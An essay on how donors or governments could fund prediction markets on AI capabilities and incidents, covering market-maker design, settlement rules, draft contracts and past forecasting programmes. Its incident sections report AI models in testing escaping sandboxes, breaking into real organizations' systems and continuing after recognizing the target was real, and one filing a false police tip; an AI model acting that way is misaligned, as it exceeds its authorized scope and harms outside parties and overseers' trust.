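With the same $55,000, a donor could have covered the worst-case losses of ten LMSR markets that opened at 50%, each with *b* at about $7,900. Someone who correctly moved one of them from 50% to 70% would have earned about $650 on average. The $30 a day in rewards would instead have gone to traders who leave offers open, whether or not they know anything about AI. Traders who do know something benefit indirectly, because they find more offers to accept. With an LMSR, the sponsor pays only if the price ends up closer to the truth than it began, and keeps its money if nobody has anything to add and trading stops before the outcome is known.

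A subsidy can buy a lot of liquidity in a market that provides little information, such as Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. In February 2026 somebody added about $70,000 of liquidity rewards to this market. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compared the order book in the week before with the three days after. The quantity on offer rose 12- to 23-fold, depending on how many price levels one counts, and the number of traders posting offers rose from 302 to 639. There were enough offers to fill a $100,000 purchase of "yes" only 4% of the time before the rewards, and all of the time afterward. Telonex sells data on these markets, and this is one case over a few days, but the change came within minutes of the payment and is too large to be chance.

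Traders had no new evidence about the Second Coming to bring to the market, so the $70,000 could not have bought a better forecast. It did make the price more expensive to move, which may matter to a sponsor who fears manipulation. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* likewise predicts that professional liquidity will improve the terms on which people trade before it improves the forecasts, though its evidence comes from simulated data. A trader who commented on the essay in Justified Posteriors added that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a deep market and a price that implies high confidence without contributing any new information.

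People who post offers also have good reason to avoid well-informed traders. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Regular market makers earned 91% of their profit by buying the underpriced side of the bet and holding it to settlement, and under 9% from buying and selling before then. The paper suggests that market makers keep their offers outside the range in which news is likely to move the price, so informed traders find little worth accepting. In its model, those traders go instead to an LMSR, where the program has to trade with them. The data include no LMSR, and five-minute Bitcoin bets differ greatly from a two-year contract on AI accidents. Still, the finding explains why an exchange has to pay people to make offers close to the middle.

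### When the price jumps around

A trader who leaves those offers open can lose money when news arrives. Suppose a trader offers to buy 100 contracts at 28 cents and to sell 100 at 32. A rumor about a new model sends the price to 60, and somebody buys all 100 at 32 before the trader can cancel the offer. The trader moves the offers up to 58 and 62. Then the rumor turns out to be false, and somebody sells the trader 100 contracts at 58. The trader has sold for $32 and bought back for $58, losing $26. That is most of a $30 daily reward, even if the trader receives the whole pool.

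The sponsor pays the same on such a day but gets less for its money. As *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains, people who post offers in an order book can cancel or change them when news comes. They are likely to do so just when an informed trader most wants to trade. According to the 2025 fundraiser, this would seldom be a problem for AI, because the chance of an important event within a year doesn't usually change much from day to day. That seems right for most days, but a surprise release from a laboratory is the exception, and it is also when people will look at the price.

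An LMSR, by contrast, sells contracts all the way up from 30 cents to 60 and buys them back at the same prices on the way down, so the false rumor costs the sponsor nothing. A lasting price change does cost the sponsor money, and it can't cancel its offers. If good news about a benchmark raises a contract from 50 cents to nearly $1 in an afternoon, the sponsor can lose almost the full *b* ln 2 that day and have hardly anything left to pay for later forecasts. But the sponsor knew its maximum loss in advance, unlike someone posting offers in an order book. Dalen (2025) adds in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* that a sponsor should expect a deficit proportional to the liquidity it provides.

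The choice between rewards and an LMSR depends mostly on how many people would trade anyway. For a popular question about which company will lead a ranking, rewards could attract professionals who already know the exchange. For an obscure question about failures in hospital software, only three people in the country may know anything useful. An LMSR would pay them for what they know without making them wait for someone to take the other side of the trade.

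### Interest on long contracts

Questions about AI often take years to settle. As the first section showed, the interest traders would lose by tying up their money for a year can deter them from correcting a price that is wrong by a few cents. Over five years, the longest term that the essay in Justified Posteriors proposes, it can deter them from correcting much larger errors.

If informed traders agree that an event has a 1% chance of happening within five years, a "no" contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen is worth 99 cents on average at the end. If government bonds pay 4% a year, 81 cents in bonds will grow to the same amount. Informed traders who plan to hold to the end won't pay more than 81 cents for "no", so they have no reason to correct a "yes" price of up to 19 cents. Others would buy "no" anyway, hoping to sell it early once more traders came around to their view. But a reader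 who took a price of 19 cents to mean a 19% chance would greatly overestimate the probability.

Interest on traders' positions largely solves this. In 2025, Polymarket began paying 4% annual interest on some long contracts to encourage people to hold them, as blocmates reported in *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* (2025). In early December 2026, it still advertised 4.00% on positions in eligible markets. Polymarket checks the value of each trader's holdings at a random moment every hour and pays the interest daily.

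Polymarket's March 2026 list of eligible markets had thirteen entries, including the next US presidential election, a ceasefire in Ukraine and the political survival of several heads of government, but none was about AI. The company pays the interest from its own treasury and can change the rate or cap the payments at any time, so buyers of a five-year contract can't count on five years of interest.

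Kalshi's offer is broader, paying 3.50% on cash and all open positions to US users whose balance averages at least $250. The broker Interactive Brokers advertised 3.13% on the forecast contracts it sells. Vitalik Buterin's complaint that most prediction markets pay no interest therefore no longer applies to some of the largest trading venues. In the five-year example, a steady 3.5% would narrow the range of uncorrected prices from 19 cents to less than 4, but Kalshi's rate is also variable.

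A sponsor could guarantee the interest. If traders had $1 million in a set of AI contracts, 4% interest would cost the sponsor $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over five years. The money would go to everyone who held a contract, including those whose predictions were wrong.

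## What could a contract on AI incidents or capabilities settle on?

A sponsor wastes its spending on liquidity and interest if traders cannot agree at the end on who won. The essay in Justified Posteriors sets four tests for a workable contract: anyone can check the outcome, the source keeps publishing the same measurement for as long as the contract runs, the outcome is too big for one trader to manipulate, and people care enough about it to trade. Its example of failure is a contract on whether AI will have caused Cheerios sales to double by 2030. Nobody can observe the cause, a trader with a few million dollars could distort the sales, and few people care about the answer.

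A sponsor's money can attract some trading. Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a tool for checking how contracts will settle, found $125 of trading in a day and less than $1,000 of liquidity in a contract on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. A few thousand dollars would change that. But money can't fix badly written rules, and a bigger market leaves more people with a grievance when the rules fail. When the rules of one Kalshi contract didn't cover what had happened, Kalshi paid everyone at the last traded price, 74 cents for "no" and 26 for "yes". A trader who had backed "yes" complained to the CFTC, according to the law firm Steptoe.

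### One benchmark, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Its organizer, the nonprofit ARC Prize, compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. Frontier models scored under 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Soon afterward, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

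A hypothetical contract listed then, paying $1 if any model scored 80% by the end of November, would have looked easy to check, since ARC Prize publishes the scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one set-up and 70.3% on another that month. Holders of "yes" and "no" could each have cited an official score.

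The set-ups differ in what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects, so every developer's model faces the same conditions. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the developer built. OpenAI thinks the standard set-up understates its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on those two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%. The same model's official score, on tasks that ARC Prize keeps private, was 7.8%. A contract has to name the set-up and the tasks, but its writer needn't decide which figure is fairest.

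Traders could also dispute which reasoning setting counts and whether a cost limit applies. On the standard set-up, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum run cost $26,098, although ARC Prize caps its evaluations at $10,000 per run. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000, so a contract on "the top score on the leaderboard", read literally, would exclude the record.

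Rules can also change after people have traded. In April 2026 ARC Prize began comparing models with the median human player instead of the second-best. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* would have preferred to keep the original scoring but had to accept the new version, because recalculating the scores requires private results that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The change added about half a percentage point, which hardly matters to a contract with a 50% threshold but was more than GPT-5.5's entire score that spring.

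### Saturation and unreleased models

Before July 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 52% chance that some model would reach 50% on the benchmark by the end of the year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. Part of the last jump came from the adapted set-up, but GPT-6 Astra also passed 50% on the standard one, so a five-year contract on the benchmark would have been useful for about six months.

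Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, a contract on the top score provides no information. The sponsor can keep an old benchmark useful for a while by listing contracts on the cost at which a model can reach a high score, or on when trailing models will catch up. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, scored only 5.81% in October. ARC Prize plans a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, so a sponsor could also list short-term contracts and replace them as new versions come out.

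No benchmark contract covers a model that its developer keeps private. ARC Prize tests some models before release and promises to publish the results within 30 days of release. A model could therefore pass a threshold in May, be released on 20 June and appear in the results on 15 July, too late for a contract that expired on 30 June. Counting models by release date and allowing a month for publication fixes this, but the contract's price will still partly reflect when traders expect companies to release their models.

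Measures of task length have no maximum score, so they should stay useful longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimates are rough. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under 2 hours to over 20. The outcome of a contract on whether a model like that reaches five hours would depend heavily on which tasks METR happened to use. A contract on whether the bottom of the range passes a threshold would be sounder, though it would pay out later.

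Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can see more than outsiders and have no product to sell. But they choose which models to test and which findings to publish, and may have good reason to keep a dangerous result secret. Their results could settle a contract if they promised to run a stated test and publish a pass or fail by a stated date.

### The Arena contracts

Kalshi and Polymarket settle their popular "best AI model" contracts on Arena's public ranking. Under *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for these contracts, the winner is the model ranked first at 10 a.m. Eastern time, regardless of later revisions. Ties are broken by score, then number of votes, then release date.

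Polymarket checks two hours later and settles on which company made the winning model. In October 2026 Google won there, while all three models Kalshi had listed lost, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Both exchanges settled correctly, but a reader who took Kalshi's result to mean that no well-known company had won would have been wrong.

Exchanges also need rules for what happens if the ranking disappears. One contract on a score of 1650 settles as "no" if the leaderboard closes permanently, according to rules reproduced by Accrue. Polymarket's company contract would settle as "Other". The price of each contract therefore partly reflects the chance that the leaderboard will close. Developers can also tune models to please the people who vote, so Arena's ranking is easier to game than a national statistic.

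Polymarket's October contract drew $4.2 million, and its December 2025 contract drew $36.3 million. A sponsor would do well to copy the precise rules of these contracts but spend its money on something more informative than the ranking.

### Who counts AI incidents?

Incident contracts have no equivalent of Arena to settle on. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Their definition of an AI incident is sensible for research but far too broad for settling contracts, because it includes events in which AI "directly or indirectly" causes injury, disruption, loss of property or infringement of rights.

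If a contract settles on a public register of incidents, the result depends heavily on the person or program keeping the list. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page has an entry for a break-in by Claude Opus 4.7, which reached a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The entry is dated 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed the break-in. The database also has an entry for incorrect titles and authors' names in citations that Claude produced for a court filing. A simple count would treat the break-in and the bad citations as one incident each.

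The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, covers that break-in and two others. The entry is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. A contract on incidents in July would therefore count the Opus 4.7 break-in if it used the first register, but not if it used the OECD's.

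Legally required reports have stricter definitions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the rules for high-risk systems, so a contract writer would have to check which duties apply while the contract runs.

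California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers a few kinds of serious events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It probably would not cover the 2026 break-ins.

| Source | What it counts | Who decides | How late | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
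| AI Incident Database | Harms and near misses, large or small | Editors, using submitted reports | Whenever somebody reports the event | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Mostly software | Whenever the press covers the event | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The provider, then a national authority | Usually within 15 days of the provider learning of it, sooner for the gravest | The Act does not require publication |
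| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | The developer, then the state | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | A yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 |

The public registers have loose definitions, and most sources with strict definitions are not public. California's yearly summary could settle a contract, but traders would wait a long time for a number they could not check. An authority could improve on this most cheaply by publishing a dated count of the reports it receives, by type and without names.

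### Better reporting raises the count

Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents in one year, and 20 become known. The next year they cause 80, but developers search harder and 32 become known. A register of known incidents would show a 60% rise, although actual incidents fell by 20%. A contract that settled on the register's count would pay people who had predicted that developers would search harder.

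On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into systems at three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). CyberScoop reports that two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. A wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

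The known total rose because Anthropic looked for incidents, and a company that never looked would have none on record. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) urges other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. If they do, the count will probably rise again. It is also unclear what counts as one incident, since Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, which Anthropic treats as a single incident.

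One remedy is to pay independent auditors to search a random sample of runs the same way every quarter and publish the incident rate. Developers would have to give them access. Another is to base contracts on harms too visible to hide, such as a hospital turning away ambulances, although the hospital might not know that an AI system was responsible.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder. It claimed to have seen somebody who matched the suspect's description, though the website gave none. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October, 83 days after the test. The police called the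 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A contract could cover whether an AI model will give false information to a US police force between 1 July and 30 September without anyone asking it to. Its settlement depends on how the rules treat news published after 30 September.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The event must happen by 30 September, and the exchange settles on 1 October from what is public | "No", although the event had happened |
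| The event must happen and become public by 30 September | "No", correctly |
| The event must happen by 30 September and become public by 31 December | "Yes" |

The middle rule is clear, but it makes traders forecast whether disclosure will be prompt as much as how AI will behave. The last rule is the best of the three, though it ties up traders' money for three more months. A contract covering only September would invite a worse dispute, because the model acted in July, Anthropic found out in September and the public learned in October.

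Besides dates, traders could dispute what counts as an incident. A message in a spam folder might not qualify if the contract required harm. If it required the model to disobey instructions, traders could argue for weeks over whether it had. Anthropic had told Claude not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

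### What "directly attributed" means

Manifold's users have already had this sort of argument over the market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, which defined a serious incident as one involving death, serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. For one option, traders had to judge whether such an incident could be "directly attributed to misaligned agent behavior". The creator promised to require unambiguous proof that the AI system had acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals that neither its users nor its developers intended.

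One trader objected that the evidence is never direct and unambiguous, and suggested openly basing the question on what the creator would believe. The creator replied that official confirmation of AI's direct involvement would generally be enough, but kept the strict wording for the option on misaligned agents, which traders put at 38%. It is hard to know how much of that figure reflected traders' expectations about AI rather than their guesses about how the creator would rule.

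The Opus 4.7 break-in shows how hard the standard would be to apply. The model's developer had given it the task of attacking, and the testers had falsely told it that it was in a simulation. It recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. Even with a full transcript, reasonable people could disagree about malice and intent.

Letting one person decide the outcome ensures that a contract will settle, but traders then have to predict that person's judgment as well as the event. Manifold's market *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* relied on the Forbes writer Rob Toews to judge his own prediction for 2025. The market stood at 40%, and one trader wrote that with stricter criteria and a different judge they would gladly bet it down to 20%. Contracts settle better on facts that somebody can document, such as the length of an outage, than on an AI system's motives.

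### Why catastrophe contracts misprice

A contract on a global catastrophe may be worthless to the winner however it is worded, because the catastrophe could cause the exchange to collapse, kill the winner or leave nothing to buy.

Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe, and let *s* be the share of a dollar's ordinary usefulness that would remain afterward. A "yes" contract pays a dollar worth only *s*, with probability *p*. The money spent on it would also have lost usefulness in a catastrophe, so a trader who ignores interest and risk breaks even at a price of

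*π* = *ps* / (1 − *p* + *ps*).

If *p* is 10% and money is fully useful after a disaster, the price is 10 cents. If a dollar keeps only a fifth of its usefulness, the price falls to about 2.2 cents, and if it keeps none, the price falls to zero. In either of the last two cases, someone who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster would gladly sell "yes" at 5 cents, because they would have to pay out only when money had lost most or all of its usefulness.

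Lost interest on long contracts can leave a price too high, as the five-year example showed, while a payout that would be useless to the winner pushes it too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. A larger subsidy doesn't help, because it only adds to the useless payout, and the sponsor may no longer exist to provide it.

Winners could collect on contracts about smaller disasters. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and banks would keep operating after an event of that size. Such contracts would still be expensive to subsidize if the event were rare, and some would be bets on crimes.

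### How much nearer indicators can tell

A sponsor could instead ask about warning signs. The price of a warning sign isn't the price of a catastrophe, though, and somebody has to connect them. If *W* is the warning sign and *C* the catastrophe, then

P(*C*) = P(*W*) × P(*C* if *W*) + P(not *W*) × P(*C* if not *W*).

Suppose a market puts the chance of the warning sign at 30%, and the chance of catastrophe without the sign is 0.5%. If the chance of catastrophe with the sign is 2%, the overall chance is just under 1%. If it is 10%, the overall chance is about 3.4%. The market provides only the 30% figure. Traders can't reliably provide the others, because contracts on them would again pay out after a catastrophe.

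Warning signs are still worth forecasting for their own sake. One candidate is how often models break out of a standard test environment. Auditors could repeat the test on every new model, so this measure would be easy to check and fairly stable. But a model's behavior can depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but convinced itself it was still in a simulation, while an unreleased model stopped once it decided its target was real.

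A contract could settle on official findings that a model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking a well-defended network. These findings would warn of a risk earlier than actual incidents would, but a model can have a dangerous ability without causing an accident. A contract could instead settle on real break-ins that interrupt a service. These are closer to what a government needs to prevent, and they are harder to conceal than the break-ins that victims missed in the Anthropic case. However, a year with few reported break-ins could mean either that systems were safe or that detection was poor.

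### Two draft contracts

A capability contract could make further use of ARC-AGI-3 by adding a limit on cost:

> This contract pays $1 if ARC Prize publishes a model's score of at least 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set by 31 July 2027. The developer must have put the model on general sale by 30 June 2027. The run must use the Standard harness, not the Provider Adapter harness, and may use any reasoning level. It must cost no more than $2,000 at the prices ARC Prize reports, and the developer must have offered those prices to the public for at least 30 days by 31 July 2027. If ARC Prize changes its scoring, the new rules apply unless it also publishes a score under the old ones. If it stops testing on the Standard harness before publishing a qualifying score, the contract settles at its average price over the 30 days before ARC Prize announces that it is stopping.

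The extra month matches ARC Prize's publication policy, and the 30-day price rule stops a developer from qualifying with a brief discount. The headline scores don't settle the contract's question, because GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on this set-up cost thirteen times the limit. A sponsor should also ask ARC Prize to commit in writing to running the tests, and should perhaps pay for them.

An incident contract needs a longer wait and a narrower event:

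> This contract pays $1 if an AI agent gains access to an outside organization's computer system without the owner's permission and without its own operator intending it, and the organization suspends a service to the public for at least 24 hours as a result. The agent must first gain access between 1 January and 30 June 2027, regardless of when the access is discovered. The affected organization, the agent's operator, its developer or a national cybersecurity agency must publicly confirm the access, the AI agent's role and the suspension by 31 December 2027. Press reports and incident register entries are not enough by themselves. Events during testing count, and nobody has to prove malice. The sponsor names three judges before trading begins and bars them from trading. They decide disputes by majority and publish their reasons.

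The six-month confirmation period would have been long enough for the Philadelphia tip and the break-ins of April to July 2026. But the tip did not cause the outage that this contract requires and, as far as is known, neither did the break-ins. The contract's price would reflect the chance that such an event happens and that somebody admits it. To estimate the chance of the event alone, a sponsor would also have to pay for investigations, starting with unexplained outages.

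## What happened when governments and donors funded forecasts before?

Neither of the two draft contracts would settle before the second half of 2027, and questions about jobs would run for years, so somebody would have to keep paying in the meantime. US agencies have funded forecasting markets on and off since the early 2000s, but few stayed open for long, and the first closed before anybody had traded.

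### The Policy Analysis Market

In the summer of 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to open a market in which members of the public would trade contracts on the Middle East with their own money. Robin Hanson, the inventor of the LMSR, helped design it. Most of the planned contracts covered broad conditions in eight countries, such as political instability, military activity and economic growth, and traders could have bet on combinations of them. DARPA hoped to have 10,000 traders by January.

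Two Democratic senators attacked the plan on 28 July, a few days before registration opened. Ron Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The examples on the market's website included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. Wyden and Dorgan (2003), in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, said that $600,000 had been spent so far, about $150,000 more was to come, and a further $8 million had been requested for the next two fiscal years.

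The senators objected on moral and diplomatic grounds. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel if he learned that the Pentagon had set up an online casino where people could bet on his overthrow. Both senators feared that terrorists would trade anonymously, to make money or to mislead. Wyden also said a newly released report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that agencies weren't reading the evidence in their own files, and he wanted them to fix that first.

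Wyden and Dorgan said several times that they did not know the details because their only source was the website. Wyden was also already fighting the official in charge, the retired admiral John Poindexter, over a surveillance programme called Total Information Awareness. The Senate's defense bill would have cut off the market's funding, but the House's would not, so an outcry before the two chambers reached a compromise was useful to him.

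DARPA cancelled the market a day later, on 29 July. The Senate's Democratic leader gave a speech about it, printed in the Congressional Record as Daschle (2003), *Trading in Death*, and its Republican leader, Bill Frist, wrote to two committee chairmen about the funding. Hillary Clinton, then a senator, called the plan "a futures market in death". Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, defended DARPA's imagination in general but told reporters, according to KSL, "It sounds like maybe they got too imaginative". DARPA's director told The Washington Times (2003) that the money would go to "other more fruitful pursuits", and Poindexter resigned the same week.

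Hanson still regards the cancellation as a lost chance to learn, and Hanson (2007), *The Policy Analysis Market*, is subtitled "A Thwarted Experiment". The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz protested the cancellation at the time in a newspaper article. Dorgan (2003), in *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, replied that markets had failed to predict the collapse of Enron and of the dot-com companies, and that no responsible official would make life-and-death decisions based on a market. His examples show that markets make mistakes, which nobody disputed. The experiment could have shown whether this market would make more mistakes than the CIA's analysts.

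An AI incident market would be open to the same attack. The draft contract on interrupted services is uncontroversial enough to defend at a hearing, but a contract that paid out if fifty people died would make headlines within hours. Most people would then judge the whole programme by that contract, even if it were a small part of it.

### Another agency leaves out the money

Eight years later, the US government was paying for forecasts of much the same events, without a comparable outcry. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a contest between forecasting methods called the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five research teams recruited people to forecast the same events, and IARPA judged the results. According to Twardy (2012), in *Crowdsourcing for Intelligence Forecasting*, IARPA used a Brier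 score averaged over time, so a team that found the right answer early did better than one that found it the week before the deadline.

*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports 500 questions and more than a million forecasts in four years. One question was whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months. It was very similar to the question about Jordan that had offended the senators.

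One of the five teams, DAGGRE, ran a prediction market. George Mason University (2011) announced that IARPA had awarded it $2.2 million, rising to nearly $8.2 million if it lasted all four years. The full amount was slightly more than the sum Wyden and Dorgan had tried to block. Unlike the plan they opposed, DAGGRE did not let anyone profit from an accurate prediction, as its co-leader Kathryn Laskey explained in The EDU Ledger's *George Mason University Researchers Study Crowdsourcing for Intelligence*. Good forecasters earned points and a place on a leaderboard. Some people took a small stipend for their time, regardless of their answers.

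DAGGRE aimed to break events into parts so that people with different knowledge could help one another. A political expert forecasting whether Kim Jong Il's regime in North Korea would survive might know nothing about his health, but could build on the forecasts of someone who knew about it. More than 500 people joined within the first months, though only about half were active.

George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) reported that the method did 40% better than a simple average of forecasts over two years. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, still won. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* attributes the project's success to a select group of expert forecasters. The project also tried a market, but is better known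 for its polls. DAGGRE did not last the four years; Hanson wrote in the blog post *Announcing* in January 2014 that "DAGGRE is dead, and SciCast is born".

### SciCast

SciCast is the closest precedent for a publicly funded market on AI capabilities. The George Mason team built it with funding from an IARPA programme on forecasting science and technology that ran from June 2013 to June 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority* invited the magazine's readers to forecast developments in robotics, drones, smart cars and exascale computers (machines that can do about a billion billion calculations a second). Other questions were about the price of Google Glass, the date of the first working graphene nano-antenna, and whether a DARPA project would enter its third phase by June 2015.

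SciCast's technical strength was in linked questions. Its best-known question was whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone before the end of 2017. Suppose the market probability is 50%, and a user thinks the chance is 80% if regulators relax their rules in time and 30% if they don't. That makes two bets, each void if its condition fails. Under an LMSR with *b* at 100 points, the user could lose 92 points on the first and 51 on the second, and a simple program would set aside all 143. But the regulators can't both relax the rules and leave them alone, so at most one of the bets can lose. The software that Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) describe in *SciCast* would set aside only 92. In a real-money market on AI, the same method would reduce the sums that traders have to tie up for years, which would help those with little money to trade.

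The site's weakness was low daily use. Laskey and colleagues counted more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, but only about 200 forecasts a day. On average, each question received one forecast every four days, and each registered user made one every seven weeks. A forecast could therefore stay out of date for days after a laboratory announced a breakthrough.

IARPA did not at first allow SciCast's organizers to pay participants. When they later began making small payments for activity, it rose dramatically, whereas badges and thank-you notes had little effect. But these payments gave people no reason to forecast well, so from November 2014 to March 2015 SciCast rewarded accuracy, with $2,250 in gift cards for each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 for each of the next 135. In *SciCast Pays Huge* Hanson put the total at $86,000, though the listed prizes come to $64,125. About half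 the questions counted toward the contest at any time, so that the team could compare them with the rest.

A forecaster recalled on the forum of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, that prize money brought SciCast much more activity in its final year but also "a major cheating problem". This is one person's comment, but people have an obvious incentive to cheat when points can be exchanged for gift cards and anybody can open a second account to deliberately lose points to the first.

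IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testers found SciCast beat existing benchmarks "by up to 40%". That figure describes the best comparison, not the typical one. Even a large average gain would be little evidence of accuracy on five-year questions, because the programme lasted two years and could score only questions that had resolved by then.

SciCast closed in June 2015 when IARPA's funding ran out. The team expected to reopen that autumn with a large sponsor from science and technology, but by January 2016 it hadn't. In December 2016, about a year and a half after the market closed, Amazon delivered a package by drone to a customer near Cambridge, England, as some SciCast forecasters had predicted.

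No published figure separates SciCast's operating costs from its research costs. When a reader of Hanson's blog asked for a rough estimate, the only answer was that a project testing new technology costs far more than other projects would need to.

### Forecasting by officials

Beginning in 2010, US intelligence agencies also ran their own market on classified computers, where employees traded points on world events. It lasted about ten years, several times as long as SciCast. Because the market was classified, the agencies didn't need to recruit the public or explain it to newspapers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used 99 forecasts to compare the market with professional analysts' reports and found that the market was more accurate. However, it didn't benefit anyone outside the agencies, and the case for a public subsidy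 rests on forecasts that everyone can read.

Britain's government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament rather than a market, in April 2020. In its first year, about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, or roughly eight each. The forecasters were officials already on the payroll, which keeps the cost down but leaves out the engineers in private companies who know most about AI.

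IARPA later moved on from markets to its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which paired human forecasters with statistical models for almost three years. By the time the competition ended in May 2020, IARPA reported a 10% gain in accuracy over a baseline that used only people.

The American project closest to AI policy began in 2020, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank whose main donor was Open Philanthropy, opened a public forecasting site called Foretell. Its staff divided large questions, such as where the technological rivalry between the United States and China was heading, into small ones with measurable answers. Each small question mattered little to policymakers, but the staff hoped that a set of them would show which of several futures was becoming more likely, much as the warning signs in the last section might for an AI catastrophe.

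Foretell moved from Georgetown to the University of Maryland, where it became INFER, and then to the research organization RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. AI and computer chips were among its main subjects throughout. It was cheaper to hand over than a market with open positions would have been, because the new host of a tournament takes on its questions and users but doesn't owe anyone a payout.

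INFER's questions have had one unplanned use, which is testing how well AI models forecast. A test called ForecastBench takes some of its questions from INFER and others from Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. *The Copier Line* reports that each round has 250 such questions, and that the models are shown the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. The models therefore use the crowd's forecast as an input and are also measured against it.

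### Markets on whether studies replicate

The most encouraging cases come from science. When researchers repeat a published experiment to see whether its result holds up, they can first ask colleagues to bet on the outcome. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pools four projects of this kind, on psychology, experimental economics and other social sciences. Researchers filled in a survey and then traded for 10 days to two weeks through an LMSR, with up to $100 each from the organizers. They had links to the original papers and knew how large the new studies would be.

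The markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate for 73% of 103 findings. About half of the 103 replicated. The survey, a cheaper method, was nearly as accurate.

These markets avoided most of the problems described in the earlier sections. The organizers supplied the stakes, so the markets didn't need gamblers. The markets lasted only two weeks, too short for the interest lost on the stakes to matter. Most importantly, the replications already had funding, so a definite result was on its way from a settlement source whose only job was to produce it.

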